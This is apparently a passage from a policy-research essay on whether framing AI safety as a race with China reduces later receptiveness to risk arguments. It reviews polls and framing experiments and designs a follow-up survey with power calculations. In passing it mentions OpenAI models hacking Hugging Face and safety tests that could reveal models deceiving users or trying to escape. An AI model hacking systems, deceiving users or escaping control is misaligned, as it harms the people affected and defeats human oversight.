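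The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a 5-point scale in the two experiments that measured this. The table shows the headlines' effect on concern about present harms, compared with no headlines.

| Rating of present harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
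| They are likely (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would have a large impact (1 to 10) | Not measured | -0.42 | +0.11 |

Distraction would show up as negative numbers, and only one of the six results is negative. It comes from May, and it narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance. In June, with more people, the same question gave a small positive change. Only the +0.18 result remained significant after the correction. So the evidence is against a large distraction effect, though it doesn't exclude a small one on some questions.

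Hoes and Gilardi's participants did not behave as if they had a fixed amount of concern to divide among AI risks, which is what the arithmetic model of the legislator's attitudes assumed. But stories about extinction and stories about bias both describe AI as dangerous, so believing one makes it easier to believe the other. Talk of an AI race describes AI as something to have more of. A person could easily worry about both bias and extinction and still think a pause looks foolish when they consider China.

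The experiments also tested how the risk frame affects other concerns, which is the reverse of the effect that matters here. Participants rated the harms right after reading the headlines, and nobody then tried to persuade them of anything.

### Asking people which message would move them

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to find out which messages would get the public to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, a respondent saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

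Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

This method ranks messages against each other but doesn't show whether any of them changes opinions. The existential messages could have ranked last and still changed opinions more than no message would. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did change people's views, at least about what AI could do. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can also lower a theme's average substantially. Trippenbach and colleagues report that this happened to the mental health theme because of a single message about using AI as a therapist.

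The test left out competition with China, so it can't show how a competitive frame would have ranked. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, all of which have a view on the subject. The paper openly argues for mobilising the public against AI risk.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend a different kind of substitute reason. They argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, and that the resulting public pressure will produce rules that also reduce the catastrophic risks. This argument faces the same uncertainty as the China argument. A mother who joined a campaign because a chatbot harmed a teenager may go on to support a treaty on superintelligence, or she may leave the campaign once chatbots have age checks. The researchers asked each respondent for preferences only once and did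 not test which of these happens.

The focus groups in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) came closer to testing a sequence of arguments. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. Engagious ran two rounds, in late July and in August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script started with current problems such as jobs, harm to children and data centres, moved on to catastrophic risks, and finished with regulation. This order was meant to make the catastrophic risks more credible by first addressing people's present worries.

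The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that people stopped seeing talk of future risks as fearmongering.

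A real incident may well persuade better than a famous person's prediction, but Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction. Its summary doesn't give the number of participants or name a client. Everyone heard the reasons in the same order and in one sitting, so the test can't show whether starting with jobs and children helped or hurt the later argument about catastrophe.

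Two of its observations are still relevant to competitive frames. In the July round, people supported the proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner can win support for an off switch without convincing people of the danger. Some conservative men objected that if America regulated itself, nothing would bind China, but most of those who raised this supported a binding international agreement. They wanted China under the same rules, which is different from wanting America to win.

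Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can track how their opinions change. In one such survey, Brewer found that using technology news predicted changes in support for AI. However, people choose their own news, and those who read a lot about technology differ in many other ways from those who don't. The researchers also didn't control what anyone read first.

### What the public already wants

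American polls suggest that most people already want safety measures, although many campaigners talk about China because they expect warnings about danger not to persuade people. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% supported more regulation in October 2026, up six points since December 2025, while 12% wanted less. Majorities of both Democrats (74%) and Republicans (61%) wanted more.

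The AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% said AI was developing too fast also asked what the government's priorities should be. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about human control but differed much more on competition. On these figures, the risk frame starts with more support than the competitive frame and divides the parties less.

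The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a June online survey of 1,007 likely voters. Respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The survey also asked about several kinds of testing and review, and one of those questions mentioned national security.

| Measure | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |
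| A formal review process before release | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| Federal testing for national security | 59% | 56% | 65% |

Republicans supported the national-security version 7 points less than ordinary safety testing, and Democrats supported it 16 points less. These results don't support the claim that safety must be framed as national security to win over Republicans. But this isn't a clean test of the frame, because the proposals differ in more than their rationale. Someone might support safety testing but distrust federal security agencies. Republicans were also more supportive of export controls than Democrats, by 72% to 61%.

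The 78% figure should also be read with caution, because the survey described the mandatory standards as guardrails against bioweapons and AI that evades human control, while the alternative made users responsible for any illegal activity. People who chose the standards had therefore just read a brief description of AI's risks. Similarly, 84% agreed that loss of control is a serious risk that Congress should address, but people tend to agree with survey statements.

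Democrats and Republicans differ more on how serious the danger is than on whether Congress should act. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (September 2026) reported that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, the parties were five points apart on whether Congress should deal with loss of control. Trump's attacks on AI warnings may have driven the parties apart over the summer, or Republicans may agree that the risk needs attention without considering it very serious. Because the two polls asked different questions, comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

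Many people can also support AI safety without considering it a high priority. When Trippenbach's organisation surveyed five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The one remaining use for the China argument may be to draw attention to a cause that most people support but few think about. Schiff and Schiff's emails to state legislators give little reason to expect this to work, since emails about competition drew no more engagement than emails about ethics.

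### Wanting the lead as well

Americans also want their country to lead in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% gave it a 10. RAND described the results as "a resounding yes" to the question of whether Americans see AI as a contest the country must win. It paid for the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

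Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that, of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 43% called US leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not important at all. Including "somewhat important" raises Pew's figure from 43% to 77%, near RAND's 72%. That is a reasonable comparison because RAND's figure includes scores as low as 6 out of 10, which suggest only moderate importance.

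Pew's breakdown by party and age is more useful to a campaigner than the average. US leadership in AI was extremely or very important to 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, and to 56% of people aged 65 or over but only 26% of those under 30. Many older Republicans therefore already accept the premise of a competitive frame, while many young Democrats don't. When asked which country was more advanced in AI, 36% said China and 12% said the United States. The argument that America's lead is large enough to allow some safety rules therefore relies on a lead that most people don't think exists.

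Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI and also want safety rules. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report a survey that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness. It found that 79% of adults thought it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Given the size of those two majorities, at least 59% of adults must have held both views.

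### When the lead is the price

Holding both views is easy until a question sets them against each other. Several pollsters have done this, in different words.

| Poll | What caution might cost | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Slower development | 80% for keeping the rules, 9% for speed |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 for caution, 2 in 10 for speed |
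| Change Research, April 2026 | The lead in AI, which China might take | A majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026 | Falling behind | Split |

Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI "to manage potential risks to the U.S." and a rapid one to stay ahead. Voters could choose the careful approach without saying they would accept second place, which made caution fairly easy to choose.

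The polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters more bluntly whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority did. Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats, but more of them supported the rules than opposed them. In the company's earlier survey, in March 2025, majorities had backed both stricter rules at home and keeping America's lead.

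The main evidence on the other side comes from Politico. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's report that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Many, especially Trump voters, also prioritized keeping the lead over other countries, including China.

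Support for caution may fall from the top of the table to the bottom because the questions ask people to give up more for it, but the polls differ in too many other ways to prove this. They used different samples and ran at different times. Gallup and Change Research asked about rules, while Politico asked about slowing down, which is a bigger request. By September, the president had also spent weeks arguing that restrictions would benefit China. All the polls predate the midterm elections of November 2026, so they can't show whether the campaigns changed anyone's mind.

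The two answers in the Politico figures differ so much that at least some people who think AI could destroy humanity must be unwilling to slow down if it means falling behind. A campaigner who wants a pause would have to address their concern about China. Promising that safety will win the race is only one way to do that. The men in Engagious' focus groups wanted to know that China would have to stop too.

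### Why a preference is not a framing effect

A poll records what people choose after reading a question. To find a framing effect, researchers have to give different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare the results. For example, if a poll finds that 80% of people prefer careful development to a race with China, a month of advertisements that frame AI as a competition could still lower that support to 60%, raise it to 90%, or leave it unchanged.

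People who rate competition as important may also differ from others for reasons unrelated to any message. Pew found that older Republicans care more about the lead in AI. If they are also less willing to accept a pause, the cause may be a long-standing dislike of government restrictions rather than talk of China.

Nearly all the questions that mention China present it as a reason to move faster. They ask respondents to choose between safety and staying ahead, as opponents of regulation do. The early visitors told the legislator that safety was the way to stay ahead, but none of the trade-off polls offered that option. The polls therefore measure how well support for caution holds up against the opponents' argument, but not how people respond to that argument after hearing the advocates' version first.

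The alternative offered in a poll question can change answers more than any of the frames in the experiments did. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 63% of voters chose a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory standards. Both results come from the same 1,007 people, so supporters and opponents of a pause could each cite the survey. Neither result is evidence that anyone changed their mind about a ban.

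The institute showed different voters different wordings of some questions. This can reveal a framing effect if only the reason given changes between versions, but the effect would be on answers people gave a few seconds later. To measure later receptiveness, the institute would have had to return to the same voters with a new argument.

High support also makes an effect harder to detect. When 84% of voters already agree that Congress should address loss of control, a risk message can win over only the remaining 16%, so its effect could look small whether or not an earlier message about China had weakened it. Respondents were divided on Politico's question about slowing down and perhaps falling behind, so an argument could move more people in either direction.

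## Whether AI differs from the environmental cases

The study of German electricity customers is the closest anyone has come to studying someone like the legislator. The customers heard one reason, saving money, for months before researchers asked them about the environment. The tips about money did not make them care less about the environment than customers who got no tips. If AI resembles household electricity, the legislator's early visitors probably missed an opportunity but did no further harm. But AI differs from household electricity in several ways. Some of the differences make it more likely that she will later be less open to an argument about danger or to the action it supports, and others make it less likely.

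### When the two reasons disagree

A customer who switches off a lamp both saves money and cuts emissions. Even if the euro tips had made her stop thinking about carbon entirely, she would still have had a financial reason to switch it off.

A legislator who has learned to care about the lead over China has a reason to refuse a pause, because winning a race can conflict with slowing down. An electricity customer who has learned to care about her bill only has one fewer reason to help the climate. This difference is the strongest reason to expect that framing AI safety this way will make people less receptive to later safety arguments, even though the electricity trials found no similar effect. It applies much more to a pause than to testing, which can help with both winning and safety.

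The environmental experiments rarely tested cases where the two reasons conflict. For example, a country can make its energy supply more secure by mining its own coal, so people who learned to support wind farms for the sake of security might be easily persuaded to support coal mines. None of those experiments included a question about coal. In the health care experiment, where cost and equality did conflict, the first frame also affected opinions about taxes and immigration.

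### Security as a reason for restraint

However, developing AI quickly isn't always in the national interest. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that racing to build AI far cleverer than people would endanger the racing country, because its rival might win, the race might start a war, or both countries might lose control of the AI they had built.

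The argument about war starts from the fact that a government can count its rival's missiles but can only guess how capable its rival's AI is. Two governments could therefore both expect to win a war, or one could attack because it feared that the other was about to gain a permanent advantage. Rendall and colleagues admit that there are reasons to doubt this. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and both America and China have nuclear weapons.

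States have sometimes accepted limits for the sake of security. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because an effective defence on one side would have encouraged the other to build more missiles. The same reasoning may have influenced respondents in Zhang and Dafoe's survey experiment, where the one article that clearly changed opinion warned that an arms race could cause a war.

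Security concerns can lead a listener to favour restraint, but only if she holds beliefs that the competitive frame usually leaves out. The argument that an uncontrollable system would threaten America too depends on her accepting the risk frame's claim that AI could escape control. She might instead hear that a big American lead would frighten China into acting rashly, but then she has to believe that the lead would be decisive, which also gives her a reason to want it.

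People who accept both claims can still choose to race. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner urged America to compete fiercely, partly because a healthy lead would give it time to work on safety later. They also quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to fall behind.

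McGuire makes a more moderate version of the security argument in *The Coming AI Backlash*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. He says safety rules and a lead over China are "not inherently in tension", because keeping American chips and models away from China would give America room to regulate. He wants the government to test AI models before release, as it does medicines. But he calls the lead "the priority on which all other national security priorities depend", and thinks a draconian pause is politically unsustainable. A legislator who learned about AI from McGuire would probably vote for testing, but would have a ready reason to vote against a pause.

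The wording of an appeal to the national interest therefore matters a good deal. Telling people "We must win" is likely to make them less receptive to a later visitor who wants a slowdown, whereas telling them "Nobody could control this, including us" should not have that effect.

### Requests that grow

The electricity tips all involved small changes, and the last took about as much effort as the first. AI campaigners often start with undemanding tests and may later ask for very demanding limits. McGuire cites two studies in which the capabilities of leading models doubled about every four months. At that rate, a country that paused alone for a year would give up three doublings, an eightfold difference, while a test that delayed a model by a week would set it back about 4%. Doubling is a crude way to describe capability, and Representative Casar would object that China would slow down too,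 but the pause is still a much larger request than the test.

This difference makes the framing more likely to reduce later receptiveness, particularly if the message was that safety requires little sacrifice in the race. A legislator who agreed to testing because it required little sacrifice may have learned to expect the same of other safety measures. Her first vote also does less to commit her to a second vote on a very different measure.

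One effect in the other direction has no counterpart in the environmental cases. A safety test can reveal that a model deceives its users or tries to escape, whereas a household learns nothing about the climate by switching off a lamp. If the China argument gets a testing law passed and the tests find something alarming, the legislator may become more worried about danger than any speech would have made her. This depends on the tests being good and on someone publishing the results.

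### Habits and opinions

People save electricity at home every day, and they can see the result on a bill. Most people do nothing comparable about AI. They have an opinion about policy, which takes no effort to hold, and they may not think about it again for weeks.

This makes one kind of damage less likely among the general public. A voter who only agrees with a remark about China has done nothing that could later persuade him that China is what he cares about. The legislator is more like the electricity customers, or an extreme version of them, because she votes, explains the vote in public and may have to defend it at the next election.

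### A public that has heard about the race already

After years of talk about an AI race, one more message about China probably changes little for most Americans. Any single message is therefore less likely to do harm, but this earlier exposure (pretreatment) could be masking harm it has already done.

Talk of an AI race has not stopped most Americans from wanting caution. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Nobody knows how the respondents would have answered if they had never heard of a race.

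The speaker's identity might matter here. A legislator learns nothing new when a technology lobbyist says that America has to beat China, but if someone who is frightened of AI says it, the legislator may conclude that even frightened people accept the race. No experiment has compared the two speakers.

### Weaker party division

American opinion on climate change split along party lines, and campaigners have worried that opinion on AI would too. The essay *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, written after the early behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed people, used climate as a warning. Half the public had become more sceptical of human-caused climate change even as the evidence and expert opinion converged. When the essay was written, views about AI risk were often weakly held and did not follow party lines, so its author thought there was still time to persuade people before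 their opinions hardened.

Concern that AI could end humanity has become more politically divided. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. Almost all of the change came from liberals, so conservatives haven't turned against the idea the way many turned against climate science. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a similar gap in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, in which 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction.

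The parties are closer on what to do. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down Politico's September survey by how people voted in 2024. It reports that 58% on the left and 44% on the right supported a pause to reduce the risks, while slightly fewer on the right (40%) wanted development to continue unabated. Voters also don't clearly favor either party on the issue. About 4 in 10 Americans trust neither party on AI, the Los Angeles Times reports, and Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, describes only a small Republican advantage in a New York Times/Siena poll.

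Because political division over AI is weak, campaigners can still talk to many conservatives directly about danger, so they have less need for the competitive frame. Weak division also leaves more people whose opinions could change, so a first message might have a larger effect than it would in a climate experiment. But people with weak opinions tend to go along with whatever they heard last, so it is hard to say whether the loss of receptiveness to safety arguments months later would be larger or smaller. If the gap YouGov found keeps growing, the climate experiments will become a better guide to AI.

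### Officials and the standards they write

None of the environmental trials experimented on officials, yet a few hundred officials may decide what happens to AI. A message that turned 3% of voters against a pause might go unnoticed, but one that turned three senators against it could decide a vote. The first reason people hear for AI safety also seems to influence them for longer when they hear it repeatedly, as officials do, although officials also hear plenty of competing arguments from opponents and staff. On balance, a message seems more likely to reduce later receptiveness to safety arguments among officials than among voters, and a reduction among officials would matter more.

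Some of that harm might not involve attitudes. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an AI race helps lower the standard AI systems must meet before the military uses them. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how anyone responded to a message.

Their argument begins with risk thresholds. Engineers call a system safe enough when its risk falls below a level society has decided to accept. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop this approach during the arms race with the Soviet Union. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought experts in a democracy should estimate the risk and let others decide how much to accept.

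Nobody has agreed on such thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies and AI safety organisations have filled the gap themselves, and have cited a race with China to justify adopting AI quickly. They also accuse these groups of using engineering terms without their original meaning. A traditional safety case uses evidence to show that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Under the strictest level of one common standard, a safety function may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies, by contrast, promise that their models won't cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or giving a number. As a result, officials might approve a military system that only looks safe.

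If Khlaaf and West are right, a weak test could become the official meaning of "safe" even if the legislator stayed as worried as ever. A study of household attitudes could not detect that change.

Khlaaf and West's argument gives little support for replacing the competitive frame with the risk frame, though, because they blame speculative talk about existential risk as well as talk of a race. Their history also shows that security talk doesn't lower standards by itself, since American engineers developed strict thresholds in the middle of a nuclear arms race. Such talk may be more dangerous where no standard exists yet, as with AI, but we can't separate its effect in their examples from the effects of commercial pressure or the military's own wish for new tools.

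### Does a little concern make things worse?

Another argument about officials says that concern about powerful AI may do harm before it does good. Some people who work on AI safety picture this as a valley, with three stages:

1. The government thinks of AI as an ordinary industry. It may still slow AI down, because voters complain about jobs or harm to children.
2. The government comes to believe that AI will decide the balance of power. It sees China as the threat, so it races and overrides the complaints.
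3. The government also comes to believe that nobody could control the most powerful systems. It now has a reason to hold back, alone or by treaty.

On this view, the competitive frame is risky because it moves the legislator from the first stage to the second. She learns how powerful AI could be and comes to fear China. A risk frame could have the same result if she believed only part of it, as Aschenbrenner's case suggests.

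Nobody has measured such a valley, so this too is an argument rather than a finding. Its weak point is that it calls the legislator's concern "a little" without separating how much she fears from what she fears. If she fears only China, fearing it more will never bring her to the third stage. The Politico respondents who thought AI might destroy humanity but didn't want to fall behind roughly fit the argument's prediction for the second stage, but they could equally have doubted that a slowdown would work or that China would join it.

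If the argument is correct and a slightly worried government responds by building AI faster, a campaigner can't assume that any increase in concern is progress. The electricity trials could not have had this problem, because a customer who is slightly worried about the climate doesn't respond by burning more coal than one who isn't worried.

### Foreign governments

American talk about AI reaches a foreign rival that may react to it. The households in the German trials had no rival that would use more electricity on hearing about their savings. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) argues that AI companies aim their warnings about China at officials in Washington, but that leaders in Beijing hear them too. If those leaders come to believe that the loser of the race will be permanently subordinate, they may try to catch up, or try to stop everyone by disrupting the supply of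 advanced chips. Either response would give Americans a stronger reason to race.

Rendall and colleagues don't think China is clearly racing to superintelligence yet, and they point out that there is less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. They worry that China may feel compelled to start racing if the American story takes hold.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to words. The Chinese measures that Werner describes, such as export limits on the metals gallium and germanium, came after Washington restricted sales of chip technology to China. Beijing would surely have noticed those restrictions even if no American had ever said "race". A campaigner's speech about testing is a very small part of what Chinese officials see, so it probably does little to speed up their programme.

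The risk is greater for a treaty, since Beijing has reason to distrust a partner that calls safety a way to win. Werner later argued for cooperation with China in the "America First" essay she co-wrote, so she apparently thought nationalist language could be acceptable when the reason behind it was a shared danger. Presenting safety as a way to win could plausibly make foreign governments less receptive to safety arguments later, but no one has measured this effect, and evidence about households can't be used to estimate its size.

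### Events that may matter more than messages

News about AI risk can reach more people than most campaigns by AI safety groups could. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July 2026. In September, a researcher left Anthropic because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Dario Amodei then called for slower development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed news of the companies' calls.

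The polls can't show how much these events changed opinion. In the same poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, but The Straits Times gives no earlier figure. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%. The poll has a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had a similar one, the margin for the change is about 4 points, so opinion may not have changed. If it did, the cause could have been the hack, the resignation, the companies' calls or the president's reply to them.

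Large events make an earlier message less likely to cause a lasting loss of receptiveness, because they give people something new to think about. They also make such a loss harder to detect, since everyone in a study hears the same news. But people still have to decide what an event means. A testable guess is that a legislator who has learned to think about control will see the hack as a system that got loose, while one who has learned to think about China may see a powerful weapon that America should own first. In that case, the early visitors' message would affect her again long after she had forgotten the visits.

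Climate campaigns have also faced shocks, such as floods and the energy crisis after Russia invaded Ukraine. In the six-country survey, the crisis people ranked first predicted which reason they preferred. A sudden AI disaster might also get strict rules passed whatever anyone had said beforehand. McGuire fears such rules would be hasty and could fail to protect people while damaging American competitiveness.

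### What carries over

| Finding from the environmental studies | Does it carry over to AI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The original reason can improve attitudes that the message never mentioned | Probably | Headlines about extinction did not generally reduce concern about AI's present harms, and may have raised it slightly |
| An instrumental reason misses that gain | Probably | Talk of winning gives people no more reason to worry about other dangers than talk of bills did, but nobody has tested this for AI |
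| An instrumental reason leaves people no less concerned than silence would | Perhaps for cheap tests, but not for a pause | The lead can count against a pause, while a lower bill never counted against saving energy |
| People judge whether a policy would deliver the promised benefit | Yes | Officials have even more cause to check than people answering a survey |
| Gains with one audience can cancel losses with another | Yes | Age groups and parties differ in how much they care about the lead |
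| Denial moves conservatives more than a new reason does | Uncertain | Party division over AI is weaker than over climate, but it is growing |
| The effects of repeated messages can last for months | Uncertain | News about AI may overwhelm the first message, or people may interpret the news through it |
| Results from students and households predict how other listeners respond | Not for officials or foreign governments | Officials have votes to defend, and governments have rivals to fear |

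## How to test for a later effect

A test for a later effect would be simple to design, though nobody has yet run one on AI messages. Researchers would give people a reason for AI safety, wait a few weeks, and then try to persuade them that AI is dangerous. The main difficulty would be finding enough people, because detecting a change in receptiveness takes a much larger sample than detecting a change in opinion.

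### Two surveys, four weeks apart

In the first survey, participants answer questions about AI and other public issues, then each read one of three short articles, chosen at random. The neutral article covers an unrelated topic, such as repairing old bridges, to represent sending no message about AI. The other two ask that companies test AI models before release, one using the risk frame and the other using the competitive frame. All three carry the same author's name.

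Four weeks later, the researchers invite everyone back and randomly assign half of each group to read the same author's argument that companies may soon lose control of their models, so the government should slow the companies down even if that narrows the country's lead over China. The other half reads another unrelated article. Everyone then rates how dangerous AI is and how much they trust the author, and says whether they support testing and whether they support a slowdown that narrows the country's lead.

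The questions about testing and a pause must be separate because, in the arithmetic model of the legislator's attitudes, the competitive frame hardly changed her support for testing but turned her against a pause. The trust question helps distinguish listeners who now care more about the competitive lead from those who think the author picks reasons to suit the audience.

The invented scores below show average support for the costly slowdown, from 0 to 100.

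| First article | Unrelated article second | Risk argument second | Effect of the risk argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| Competitive frame | 41 | 44 | +3 |
| Risk frame | 44 | 48 | +4 |

To measure final opinion, researchers compare the groups' scores after everyone has read the risk argument. People who started with the competitive frame end at 44 and those who started with the neutral article end at 46, so the frame lowered final opinion by 2 points. To measure receptiveness, researchers compare how far the argument moved each group. It moved the competitive-frame group 3 points and the neutral group 6, so the frame reduced the argument's effect by 3 points. The two results differ because the competitive frame had made people 1 point more favourable before they read the argument.

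Researchers could also ask people who never read the risk argument to rate how dangerous AI is. Their ratings would show whether the competitive frame had reduced concern about AI or only failed to increase it.

With four outcomes, two measures and two comparison groups, the researchers would have 16 results. Even if no article had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be 56%, assuming the results were independent. The researchers should therefore register one main test in advance. That test should compare receptiveness on the costly slowdown between the competitive frame and the neutral article, because the model predicts the most harm there.

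### How many people it takes

Suppose the researchers want to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so if it is 25 points on the 0–100 scale, the effect is a difference of 2.5 points. They accept a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none, and they want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size if it exists.

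Any estimate varies by chance from one sample to the next, and its standard error describes by how much. To pass the 5% test, an estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of passing, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, which makes 2.8 in total. When researchers compare two groups of n people, the standard error is the square root of 2/n standard deviations. This gives:

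n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 1,570 people in each group

That is enough for final opinion. Receptiveness depends on four averages instead of two, and each adds its own chance error, so the 2 becomes a 4:

n = 4 × (2.8 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 3,140 people in each cell

A cell is one combination of first and second article. Simonsohn (2014), in *RCode validating 2n rule*, used simulations to check the same doubling. A study with only 1,570 people per cell would have about a 50% chance of detecting the loss of receptiveness.

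If 60% of people return for the second survey, the researchers need to recruit about 5,230 per cell to end up with 3,140. The main test has four cells, so it needs roughly 20,900 recruits. Keeping the risk frame as a third option for the first article raises the total to about 31,400.

An effect of 0.1 is small, but a single article may not have a much larger one. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes cases in which one factor reverses another's effect, removes it or only weakens it. If the risk argument moves people by 0.2 standard deviations when they have heard nothing before, the required sample size depends on how much the competitive frame reduces that effect.

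| What the competitive frame does to the risk argument | Difference to detect | People finishing in each cell |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses its effect | 0.4 | About 200 |
| Cancels it | 0.2 | 785 |
| Halves it | 0.1 | 3,140 |
| Weakens it by a quarter | 0.05 | 12,560 |

The last row is the source of a rule that statisticians often repeat. Detecting a simple effect of 0.1 takes two groups of 1,570 people, or 3,140 in total. Detecting a difference between effects of half that size takes four cells of 12,560 people, or 50,240 in total, which is 16 times as many. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) derives the figure from the same two facts, that the standard error doubles and that the effect is probably smaller.

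*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) shows that a study with 80% power for the simple effect has only 10% power for a difference half that size. Any significant estimate in the right direction would then be at least 2.8 times the true difference, because a smaller estimate would not be significant.

### What a baseline question saves

Much of the variation in people's answers comes from things other than the articles, such as a decades-old dislike of regulation. If the first survey asks for participants' views on AI before they read anything, researchers can remove the part of each later answer that the participant's earlier answers predict.

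If baseline and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the baseline accounts for 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in later answers. Adjusting for it shrinks the required sample by the same share, from 3,140 to about 1,600 people per cell, which lowers the number of recruits from 5,230 to 2,670. The 0.7 is a guess, and if the correlation were 0.5, the sample would shrink by only a quarter. Averaging several questions on the same subject helps raise the correlation, because one person's answer to a single question can vary from month to month.

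Asking people's opinion before they see the message may also weaken the effect researchers want to measure. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, gave 13,163 Americans six short experiments each and measured opinion twice in four of them, chosen at random for each person. Standard errors fell by a median of 49%, but the effects shrank by about 20% on average. People may try to stay consistent with their first answer, or the first question may get them thinking about the subject.

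If the effect shrank by a similar proportion here, it would fall from 0.1 to 0.08, and the study would need about 2,500 people per cell instead of 1,600. The baseline would then save a fifth of the sample instead of half. People might be less anxious to be consistent after a month's gap, but this is uncertain because Jordan and colleagues only repeated questions within one survey. The baseline is still worth having for reasons other than sample size. It must come before the first article, because an answer collected between the two articles may already include the first one's effect.

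### People who don't come back

If 40% of participants drop out for reasons unrelated to the articles, the study only needs to recruit more people. Dropout is a much worse problem if the articles drive different kinds of people away. Suppose some readers find the risk frame hysterical and ignore the second invitation. Those who return will be more worried than those who left, and the risk frame will look more persuasive than it was.

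Unequal return rates can be a sign that dropout has biased the results, but equal rates don't rule this out, since different kinds of people could drop out after reading each article. Researchers should therefore also compare the baseline answers of the people who returned in each group. Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate (2023), in *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments*, found that 60% of the 131 articles they reviewed from a journal of political experiments didn't mention dropout at all.

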